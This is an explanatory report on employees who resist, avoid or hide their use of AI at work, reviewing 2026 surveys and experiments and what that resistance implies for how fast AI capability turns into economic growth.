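# Employee resistance to AI at work and what it implies for takeoff

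## What is employee resistance to AI, and why does it matter for takeoff?

Employee resistance to AI is deliberate behaviour by workers that reduces the use, visibility or quality of AI at their workplace. In 2026, more than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), some feared that the recordings would help build systems that could replace them.

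Resistance can be much quieter than a petition. The simplest form is not using AI, even when a tool is available that would help with the task. Other workers open the tool as often as their manager expects but work much as they did before, which is known as symbolic adoption.

Hidden use means using AI for work without telling an employer or colleagues. Although the worker has taken up the tool, an employer who cannot see where AI helps cannot teach the method to other staff or reorganise the work around it.

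Knowledge withholding means deliberately not recording or sharing know-how that could train or instruct an AI system. Even an employee who uses AI all day can do this. Firms need employees to share their know-how because much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it every day but have never written it down and often could not fully state it. One way to capture some of it is an agent skill, a file of instructions and examples that lets an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) do a job in the established way. Meta wanted to capture something more basic, such as how people pick items from dropdown menus, but its purpose was ambitious. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work".

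Academic definitions are often broader. Golgeci, Ritala and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting and alleviating AI resistance in the workplace*, define AI resistance by employees' fears, inefficacies and antipathies toward AI. But fear affects the spread of AI only when it changes what people do, and many people may fear AI and still use it daily. Inefficacy, the feeling of being unable to handle the technology, is closer to a lack of training than to refusal.

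### From capability to economic effect

Several things have to happen before an AI system's abilities make an economy richer. AI must be able to do a task, a firm must deploy it, and a worker must use it well. The time saved must then become output, and the output must show up in statistics. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI investment is a financial bubble, summarizes this as "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity", where exposure means the share of work that AI could in principle affect.

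Most obstacles to putting AI capabilities to use don't come from employees. Economist Yong Suk Lee's *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) lists seven: cost, the other investments a tool requires, data availability, governance rules, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance, and whether the output is good enough for the next stage of the work. Several obstacles other than workers' acceptance can stop a project before any employee has a say.

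*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tries to measure the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. It estimated from recorded chatbot conversations how widely people use AI for different kinds of work, then tested AI agents on scenarios drawn from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks. Adoption was lower than the share of scenarios the agents could complete. Both measurements are rough, because the conversations involved older models and some of the software tools the agents used were simulated, so the direction of the gap is more credible than its size.

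When workers refuse to use a tool, they lower the cooperation rate, which is the share of tasks on which workers make real use of a functioning AI tool provided by their employer. Symbolic adoption, or using a tool only for show, also lowers this rate, but the firm's count of active users stays high.

When employees hide their AI use, they lower pass-through, the share of saved time that turns into extra output or lower cost for the firm. Suppose an analyst finishes a report by noon with AI and tells nobody. She may spend the afternoon improving the report, starting another or resting, and her manager cannot plan around any of it. Hidden use also makes statistics on AI use less accurate, because firms that don't know their staff use AI will answer surveys incorrectly.

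Withholding know-how affects the first stage, whether AI can do the task at a particular firm. A model might do well on a general test of insurance claims but fail at one insurer because only a few experienced clerks know the rules for odd cases.

Even when employees are willing to use AI, the last steps to higher productivity take time. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, the researchers warn against assuming that rapid adoption will immediately transform productivity. Firms first have to find out where the tool helps, invest in whatever it depends on and reorganise production around it. *Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) adds factors within the team, including its members' existing skills, how long they take to learn the tool and how flexible their objectives are. If a team's targets stay the same, the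 time it saves may not lead to more output.

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. Suppose all tasks take equal time, AI can do half of a firm's tasks, and the firm deploys it on 60 percent of those. Workers use it on half of the tasks where they have it. It saves 40 percent of the time on each, and half of the saved time becomes extra output. Workers then use AI on 15 percent of all tasks, which frees 6 percent of working time and adds about 3 percent to output. If workers cooperated fully, the gain would roughly double. If the firm instead deployed AI on every task it can do, and workers still used it on half of them, the gain would be about 5 percent. Because the steps multiply, resistance reduces the gain most at firms where the other steps go well, and very little at firms whose tools are poor.

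### Telling resistance from other frictions

A manager can see from usage logs that a tool is idle, but not why. The tool may be too unreliable or too expensive to be worth using on the task, in which case avoiding it makes sense. The worker may have no licence, or the employer may forbid the tool. Staff may also lack training. *When workplace technology feels like a threat, not a shortcut* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites OECD figures in which about 40 percent of manufacturing and finance employers that had not adopted AI gave a lack of skills as the main reason.

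In some occupations, hesitating to use AI is part of doing the job properly. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) cites research in which judges and air traffic controllers worried about how AI assistance would affect reliability and responsibility for decisions. It also reviews earlier work on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them. Algorithm aversion is a worse reason to avoid AI than a judge's caution, but both are based on how people assess the tool.

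Asking whether the worker would use the tool if it didn't threaten their job, pay or standing sorts most of these cases. If they would, the threat is holding them back, and the behaviour is resistance. If they wouldn't, the cause is probably the tool, the training or the rules. For workers who hide their AI use or keep know-how to themselves, the test is whether they would disclose the use or share the know-how if their job, pay and standing were safe.

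The categories in the research literature don't consistently separate workers who object to a tool because it threatens their position from workers who would object even if their jobs were secure. *Moving beyond conventional resistance and resistors* (Cieslak and Valor, 2025) reviews 63 papers on employee resistance to digital technology and describes four pathways, which Nordqvist summarises. "Diminishing" is the fear that one's skill or role will lose value. An expert who avoids a system for that reason, but would happily use it if her position were secure, is resisting. "Burdening" happens when a tool adds work before it removes any, for example when staff have to enter the same information into an old system and a new one. They would dislike that even if their jobs were secure, and they need a better rollout. The other two pathways, loss of control and loss of contact with colleagues,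 can involve either kind of objection.

A single protest can have more than one motive. Meta's employees petitioned both because they feared being replaced and because the recordings could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. A promise of job security would not have addressed their objection to the recordings.

The best evidence that the distinction is more than verbal comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), which reports a field experiment on a large online labour marketplace. Workers competing for contract extensions relied less on AI when an HR evaluator could observe them using it. The tool was just as accurate either way, so doubts about its quality cannot explain the drop. The workers feared that visible reliance would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Being observed eliminated one in four of the potential cases in which worker and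 AI together would have beaten the AI alone. The workers were bidding for short contracts, and nobody had told them that AI would take their jobs, so the experiment is evidence about concern for standing but not much about fear of replacement.

Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether workers who refuse AI would use it if their jobs were guaranteed. Those who fear for their jobs may prefer to tell a survey that the tool is inaccurate, which is more respectable and may also be true. Other workers would keep refusing even with a guarantee, because they object to AI on principle or enjoy doing the work by hand. They are still resisting AI in the ordinary sense of the word.

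### Diffusion and the two kinds of takeoff

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use across firms and tasks. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor distinguish diffusion from adoption, which is when people and firms choose to use a product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains diffusion in this narrower sense as the changes in processes, organisational structures, laws and norms that support adoption. In either sense, diffusion can be slow even if no employee resists it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

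Takeoff is a period of sharply accelerating change, and the term has two meanings. In a capability takeoff, AI itself improves faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. The usual mechanism is AI doing AI research. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), takeoff begins with a system that automates machine-learning engineering, and research speeds up as the models improve. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

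In an economic takeoff, output grows much faster than usual. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Even that four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent in recent decades.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that AI could advance very quickly inside a few laboratories while the wider economy barely changes. Outsiders would then see little of the advance until the laboratories deployed it. Employees matter differently to the two kinds of takeoff, because an economic takeoff depends on the workforces of ordinary firms, while a capability takeoff depends mainly on the staff and machines of AI companies.

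Fast capability growth combined with slow diffusion is now plausible enough to take seriously. In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take professionals nearly five hours. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts had given AI only a 30 percent chance of solving any of those problems by 2040.

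The effect on firms' output is much less clear. *How Organizations Use AI* (August 2026) left the link between firms' use of AI and their output to future work. As technical limits recede, the result depends more on the later steps, most of which involve employees. An employer lost almost nothing when a worker ignored a poor tool in 2023, but it loses more when a worker ignores one that can do a day's work.

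People disagree about how long employees can go on making that difference. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to set the pace. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that greater AI capability will not lower the barriers to diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects will come "over decades", and he told O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast human behaviour can change. The trading firm Citadel Securities made a related point, reported in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), that a technology's ability to improve itself does not mean it will spread itself. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing camp, which thinks that sufficiently capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve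 their own deployment problems, while competition between firms and between countries would speed up adoption. On that view, today's productivity figures are little guide to what such systems will do, and better AI can eventually do without employees' cooperation. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor never based their argument on AI progress stalling, and wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their argument. Evidence has to come from workplaces, beginning with how many workers hold back.

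## How many workers hold back from using AI at work, and why?

Published estimates for 2026 of the share of workers who hold back from using AI range from 29 percent to about 80 percent. They differ so much because each survey asked different people about different behaviour. Two of the best-known figures come from companies that sell AI products or software for rolling them out, and these companies benefit when executives worry about reluctant staff.

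### What the headline surveys counted

Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to large firms, reported that 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Among Generation Z, roughly people born after 1996, the figure was 44 percent. Writer ran the survey with Workplace Intelligence, a research firm, between mid-December 2025 and late January 2026. Half of the 2,400 respondents were senior executives, so the 29 percent is a share of the other 1,200. Those 1,200 had to be using generative AI at work already to take part, so the survey missed employees who avoid AI completely.

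The word "sabotage" covered very different behaviours. Writer's examples are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) adds tampering with performance reviews and deliberately generating low-output work so that AI looks ineffective. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot for a quick summary may be keen on AI, yet could be counted as a saboteur alongside a colleague who fakes bad results to make the project fail. Writer's announcement gives no breakdown by behaviour.

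The 29 percent also seems to leave out some employees who did things on the list. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35 percent of employees have entered proprietary information into public AI tools, so some of them evidently don't think of it as sabotage. There is also little sign that sabotage is growing. In Writer's previous survey, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about a third of employees admitted to it, by refusing to use the tools, tampering with their performance or using tools the company had not approved.

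The 44 percent figure for Gen Z needs particular care. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) gives Gen Z as 20 percent of the full sample, which is at most 480 people. Younger workers also tend to use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 26 percent of AI users aged 18 to 49 had used it every day in the past week, compared with 20 percent of those aged 50 and over. In Writer's survey, 80 percent of Gen Z respondents trusted AI more than their manager for some tasks. The 44 percent could come from young people who like AI and ignore the rules about which tools to use just as easily as from young people who want AI gone.

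WalkMe, which is owned by the software maker SAP and sells software that helps staff use other software, surveyed 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders at large companies in 14 countries. According to WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), 54 percent of workers had bypassed AI tools and completed a task manually at least once in the past 30 days, and another 33 percent had not used AI at all. Fortune (2026) left out "at least once", combined the two groups and concluded that roughly eight in ten workers were avoiding or rejecting the technology. But the 54 percent would include someone who uses AI forty times a month and writes one email unaided. Fortune's count leaves out only the 13 percent who never did a task by hand when a tool was available.

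Blake (2026), in *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail*, an article on the small news site Auton AI News, reports that the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 11,838 workers in 40 countries. Of those whose employers expected them to use AI, 47 percent were actively resisting it, mainly because they feared losing their jobs. Blake gives neither the survey question nor the behaviour that counted as resistance, so the figure could include anything from complaining about AI to refusing to use it. The 47 percent also excludes workers who weren't expected to use AI. Gartner (2026) found in a survey of 574 Australians that 38 percent of employees were expected to use AI in their role. If that share held in all 40 countries, which is only an assumption, the resisters would make up about 18 percent of all employees.

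Gartner's other findings suggest that employee resistance is not widespread. Gartner (2025) reported that 65 percent of employees were excited about using AI at work. It also said that when AI adds little value, the usual cause is a rushed rollout, not the workforce resistance that executives often blame. In a survey of 12,004 people in early 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 88 percent of employees with access to company AI also used personal AI tools for business tasks, so at most 12 percent of that group used no AI for work.

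### How many workers use AI

Surveys of actual use are a useful check because the organisations behind them don't sell AI tools. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks use through web surveys of a randomly recruited panel of US employees. The Census Bureau asked workers in March 2026 whether they had used AI for any of 11 tasks, such as searching for information, writing or coding. Bick, Blandin and Deming run a quarterly survey of working-age adults, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. They ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and separately measure use in the past week. Poleg, who republishes the series, puts past-week use at nearly four in ten.

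Gallup's earlier figures for the year come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

| Survey | Period in 2026 | Any use | Regular use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | February | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Gallup | Second quarter | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Gallup | August | 53% | 32% | 16% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March | 55% | about 39% | about 13% |
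| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter | – | nearly 40% | – |

For Gallup, "any use" means a few times a year or more and "regular use" means a few times a week or more. For the other two surveys, regular use means at least once in the past week. The Census Bureau published its weekly and daily figures as shares of AI users, and the table shows them converted to shares of all workers.

Surveys broadly agree that between a third and two fifths of US workers use AI regularly, about one in seven uses it daily, and nearly half use it hardly ever or never. Many of that last group have no tool to refuse. In August 2026 only 49 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. Daily use also varied widely by industry. It was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance, and between 8 and 17 percent in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

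In autumn 2025 some surveys appeared to show use of AI at work falling. Futurism reported that a Stanford economist's survey had found 46 percent of respondents using generative AI at work in June 2025 and 37 percent by September. In November The Economist estimated from Census Bureau data on firms that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses. This figure is so low because the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods and services in the past two weeks, so the answers may leave out staff who draft emails with a chatbot.

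Other surveys do not confirm the fall. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that weekly use, hours of work assisted and time saved are all trending steadily upward in the economists' quarterly survey. Gallup's measure of any use rose from 46 percent at the end of 2025 to 50 percent in February 2026. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) puts use at the end of 2025 in the mid-to-high 30s, about where the Stanford survey stood after its drop. A nine-point drop in three months would be a very large change in workers' habits, and changes in the sample or ordinary survey noise seem likelier explanations. Even if use did fall, neither report gives evidence that workers caused it by refusing to use AI.

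*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links workers' use of generative AI to detailed tasks and finds that some people systematically use it for more tasks than others who do similar work. How far AI could in principle affect a worker's tasks explains only about half of the variation in use. Resistance is one of several explanations for the other half, along with training, employers' rules, the quality of the tools on offer and personal taste.

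### Fear, disappointment and habit

The best data on reasons come from Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, reported in Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*. Among employees whose organisations provide AI but who don't use it, 46 percent preferred to keep working the way they do now, 43 percent had concerns about data privacy, security and compliance, 43 percent opposed AI on ethical grounds, and 39 percent did not believe AI could help with their work. Respondents could give several reasons.

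Privacy worries and habit were nearly as common among occasional AI users, at 38 and 36 percent, as among non-users. Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness were less common among occasional users, at 25 and 22 percent, so they are more closely linked to avoiding AI altogether. Trying AI may soften these two objections, or people who hold them strongly may never try it.

Fear of being replaced is not among the main reasons Kemp lists. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, reports that some non-users in the same research cited it, along with feeling unprepared, but gives no shares. The fear is common, though. Kemp reports that in February 2026, 18 percent of US employees thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, as did 23 percent of those in organisations that had adopted AI. Hartley and colleagues found that the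 average worker, whether or not they used generative AI, saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to it within two years.

Gallup found that frequent AI users were twice as likely as others to fear displacement, the opposite of what we would expect if fear mainly kept people away from AI. People in exposed jobs have more reason both to use AI and to worry about it, and seeing a tool do their work well can be alarming. Fear can also push people to use AI if they think falling behind is the greater danger. Fear may still lead some workers to refuse AI, but widespread anxiety in a survey doesn't necessarily mean widespread resistance. Gartner argues that anxiety about job loss slows adoption, and notes that employees with a positive outlook on AI are 3.4 times as likely to be highly productive. But productivity could easily be the cause of the positive outlook, since people who get a lot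 out of a tool tend to like it.

Disappointment with the tools is easier to document. Fortune (2026) quotes a lawyer named Bloch who tried AI for legal research and found that it made up false information, even when she used products built for legal work, so a job guarantee would not make her use it. In the Census Bureau's survey, 10 percent of people who had used AI in the past week said that it saved them no time, and 3 percent said that it made their work slower. Gartner found that 19 percent of employees saved no time with AI. In WalkMe's survey, 88 percent of executives were confident that employees had adequate tools, compared with 21 percent of workers.

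Writer is the only one of these sponsors to publish figures on both job fear and other motives. Angelo reports that among employees who admitted sabotage, 30 percent cited fear that AI would take their job, 26 percent said it diminished their value or creativity, 28 percent cited security concerns, and 26 percent blamed a poorly executed company strategy. Even the people the survey labels as saboteurs therefore cited threats to themselves about as often as problems with the tool or its rollout.

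Some employees don't use AI for reasons other than fear or disappointment. Gartner found in July 2025 that 37 percent of employees could have used AI but didn't because their co-workers weren't using it. A preference for familiar ways of working is harder to interpret because it may be inertia, pride in a craft, or a polite way of describing fear.

### Rank, managers and adoption for show

AI use rises with rank. Kemp found that in organisations that provide AI, 67 percent of leaders use it a few times a week or more, compared with 52 percent of managers, 50 percent of project managers and 46 percent of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody). Gartner found that results differ even more by rank, with managers and executives making up 73 percent of highly productive users.

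Kemp attributes this gap to leaders and managers more often working at desks, where they write, plan and analyse, tasks that suit current tools. The gap is therefore not a measure of front-line resistance. Use differs by education too. According to the Census Bureau, 46 percent of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, against 16 percent of those with a high school diploma or less. Front-line staff also get less help, and Gartner says individual contributors often lack support and guidance. WalkMe found that 61 percent of executives trust AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9 percent of workers. This may be partly because executives see polished summaries but not the errors that the people checking them have to fix.

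Middle managers have their own reasons to resist AI. Gen Z respondents to Writer's survey preferred AI to their manager for tasks such as performance feedback and career advice, which are a large part of a manager's job. In the same survey, 95 percent of executives said AI was changing roles, titles and team structures. A manager who helps a team automate its work may end up with a smaller team or no job.

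Evidence that managers act on these motives is thin. Only 36 percent of employees in organisations that have adopted AI strongly agree that their manager supports the team's use of it, according to Gallup, and 35 percent of Writer's employees called their manager an AI champion. Support seems to matter, since Kemp found that 78 percent of employees who strongly agree that their manager actively supports AI use it frequently, against 44 percent of the rest. But managers may encourage AI mainly in teams where it already works well, and those who say nothing about it may not know what to recommend.

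Managers' own use of AI is also evidence that they don't reject it. TechRadar's *'Managers must find a balance'* cites Gartner research in which 46 percent of managers were experimenting with AI, compared with 26 percent of employees. But a manager can write reports with AI and still discourage its use for work that justifies the size of the team. Writer's 29 percent also includes managers, who made up half of the 1,200 non-executives.

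Some employees only pretend to adopt AI, which distorts all of these numbers. Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds*, an account of the Writer study, describes employees who pretended to use AI systems without making them part of their work. Others followed instructions superficially and kept working as before. If a manager counts how often staff open a tool, they can open it in seconds, whereas reorganising their work around it takes weeks and may expose how much of the job a machine can do.

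Workplace Insight doesn't report how many workers do this, and it would be hard to measure with an ordinary survey because people who pretend to their employer may also pretend to a pollster. In the Writer survey, 75 percent of executives admitted that their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than real guidance, so some employees may not take the strategy seriously either.

### A range for deliberate non-use

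None of the surveys directly measures deliberate non-use, where a worker has an AI tool that could help with the job but chooses not to use it at all. A rough estimate has to combine several surveys, and the calculation below is only an illustration.

On Gartner's figures, at most 12 percent of workers with access to AI don't use it. WalkMe's 33 percent is a reasonable upper figure for office workers at large companies, although some of them may have had no AI tool. In Gallup's survey, 39 percent of non-users said AI could not help with their work, and excluding that share of non-users from both figures leaves 7 to 20 percent. This calculation is crude, so a defensible range is 5 to 20 percent of workers whose employer provides AI. About half of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI, so this is roughly 2 to 10 percent of the whole US workforce.

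Fear for one's job would explain only part of this. If it motivated 30 percent of non-users, the same share as among Writer's saboteurs, about 2 to 6 percent of workers with access would be avoiding AI for that reason. Most other non-users would also be holding back deliberately, but for reasons that a promise of job security would not remove.

The evidence for the range is weak because it combines surveys of different populations in different countries, and WalkMe has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. The true figure would be lower if employers share the privacy concerns of some remaining non-users, and higher if others told Gallup that AI was useless for their work because they did not want to admit to fear.

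The range also leaves out people who use AI for some tasks and deliberately avoid it for others. They could easily outnumber the outright refusers, since around half of employees with access use AI less than a few times a week. Their choices matter more for the cooperation rate because that rate depends on tasks. WalkMe's 54 percent is the only figure that relates to this behaviour, and it doesn't distinguish skipping the tool once from skipping it every day.

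## Why do workers hide their AI use, and what does the hiding change?

Some workers whom employers count as non-users are using AI without mentioning it. Estimates of the share of AI users who hide their use range from about a fifth to more than half. As with refusal, much of the difference comes from what each survey asked.

### How many workers hide their use

The best-known figure is that 57 percent of employees hide their use of AI or present AI-generated work as their own (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The University of Melbourne ran the study with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, and surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

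Only about 32,000 of the respondents were workers, and 58 percent of those used AI on the job, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The 57 percent figure almost certainly describes those AI users, because if it described all workers, nearly everyone who used AI would be hiding it. That would mean about a third of all workers had hidden their use or passed off AI work as their own. Passing off is a loose category, though, because it arguably includes someone who sends an AI-drafted email under her own name, even if her manager knows how she writes her emails.

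Surveys by software companies give lower figures. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, found that about a third of workers kept their AI use secret. Atlassian, which makes workplace collaboration software, surveyed 1,006 US knowledge workers in April and May 2026. Nearly 80 percent said they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues, which leaves about a fifth who were not.

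The high and low figures could both be right, because a worker can be open about AI in general and still have passed off one AI-written report as her own. The Atlassian survey was also done more than a year later, in a single country. Since 94 percent of its respondents had used AI in the past month, they may be unusually comfortable with it. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that hiding has declined.

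Academic studies from 2026 are smaller but give more detail about what hiding involves. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed 100 more, along with 145 clients. Freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only when a client asked, whereas clients generally wanted to be told without asking. Many freelancers did not think they were keeping a secret. Nearly two thirds believed that clients could usually spot AI in the work, and one took a client's silence as a "silent 'yes'". Clients rated their own ability to spot it only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. A freelancer who thinks the client already knows is not resisting anything, even when the client does not know.

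*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI system and published by Anthropic. Workers often made sure that AI-assisted text still sounded like them or that they could defend its claims, but they took much less care to let others see how much effort the work had taken. Where effort came up, 82 percent let AI obscure it and 5.5 percent tried to prevent that. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. Workers also hid their AI use from managers but not from peers, and some consultants on fixed-price contracts hid from clients how much time they had saved. A language model did most of the interview coding, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern suggests that much of what workers hide is the time AI saves them.

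### What people tell researchers

People may also hide AI use from surveys, which would affect the adoption figures as well. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) noted that estimates of AI use in the same setting differ by up to 40 percentage points. They suspected social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. To test this, they surveyed 338 university students, of whom about 60 percent said they used AI and about 90 percent said their peers did. Since every student is also someone else's peer, the two figures should roughly match if students answer honestly and know what their peers do.

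The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED points out that the gap could also mean students overestimate their peers' use. A friend who uses ChatGPT for every essay is more memorable than one who doesn't. The researchers asked a second group of students to explain the gap, and according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, most pointed to shame and to worries about seeming unable to do the work. Their answers are good evidence of a stigma, but they are still students' theories about other students. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the true figure is probably close to 90 percent, an estimate based partly on seeing ChatGPT open on laptops in his own classes. He also says that only records of what students do on their computers could settle the question.

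We can't simply add 30 points to the figures for employees. Students worry about plagiarism rules and whether they are learning anything, and those concerns matter less in an office. Where an employer wants staff to use AI, Imas expects them to overstate their use. The estimates that between a third and two fifths of US workers use AI regularly could therefore be too high or too low.

### How colleagues judge AI users

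Workers have some reason to expect others to think less of them for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 497 people imagined doing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to disclose what they had used. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

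In another experiment, 1,215 people rated descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups. The researchers then had 1,718 people act as hiring managers and paid them according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users.

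The penalty also depended on the task. When candidates applied to write notes by hand, evaluators who did not use AI marked down candidates who did. When the job was sending personalised emails, which suits AI, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the work. The evaluators in these experiments judged strangers from short descriptions. Reif acknowledges that a colleague with a long reputation for hard work might be penalised much less for using AI.

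*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found a penalty even when reviewers could see the finished work. Reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9 percent lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found that the age and gender of the person described made no difference.

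Atlassian ran a similar test in spring 2026, when AI use was more common. It asked 961 US knowledge workers to evaluate the same email from an imaginary colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project. They also rated the colleague "10x lazier", but that ratio could be large because the starting figure was very small, so the drop in recommendations is more informative. When the note said AI had helped the team and the client, 51 percent recommended the colleague, compared with 43 percent when it said AI had saved time. Not mentioning AI still worked better than either.

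The penalty probably shrinks as AI use becomes normal. In the experiments by Reif and colleagues, people who used AI often were less likely to think AI users were lazy, and the number of frequent users is growing. Atlassian found that the laziness penalty almost vanished among participants whose teams celebrated AI use. *Inspired or entitled?*, a 2026 study of how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that whether someone uses AI becomes a weaker cue once everybody does. Imas compares AI to the calculator and expects the shaming to be fairly short-lived.

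But Atlassian did not randomly assign people to teams that celebrate AI, and those teams probably had more enthusiasts to begin with. The penalty was also still large in 2026 among knowledge workers, most of whom use AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and younger participants reacted more strongly. Patients have different worries from colleagues, but the result suggests that familiarity with AI does not always bring acceptance. The penalty probably shrinks first in teams and tasks where AI is already routine, and it may last for years elsewhere.

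### What workers do when an evaluator can see

Most of these experiments asked people to judge imaginary colleagues. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, reports a field experiment that tested how workers behave when their own future pay is at stake.

In July 2025 Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for remote work, to categorise 50 blurred images each. Workers chose one of 16 categories for each image, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw an AI recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. The job paid $10, and Almog told them he would invite 30 percent of them back at double the rate, guided by an HR specialist's evaluation.

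For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the HR specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted task. So in theory, relying on AI should not have counted against them.

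Workers whose AI use was private followed the AI's advice on 30.5 percent of images, compared with 26.2 percent for those whose use was visible. Final accuracy was 79.1 percent in the private group and 76.4 percent in the visible group. Workers in the visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting bad advice. When Almog simulated workers in the private group randomly ignoring 14 percent of the advice they had taken, their gains from AI fell to almost exactly those of the visible group.

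Almog explains the choice with a simple model. Suppose a worker believes her own answer is right with probability p, and the AI is right with probability κ. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If the evaluator also penalises reliance on AI, she should switch only when p is below κ − λ, where λ is the penalty measured in accuracy. When p is between those two thresholds, she keeps her own answer even though she knows the AI's is more likely to be right.

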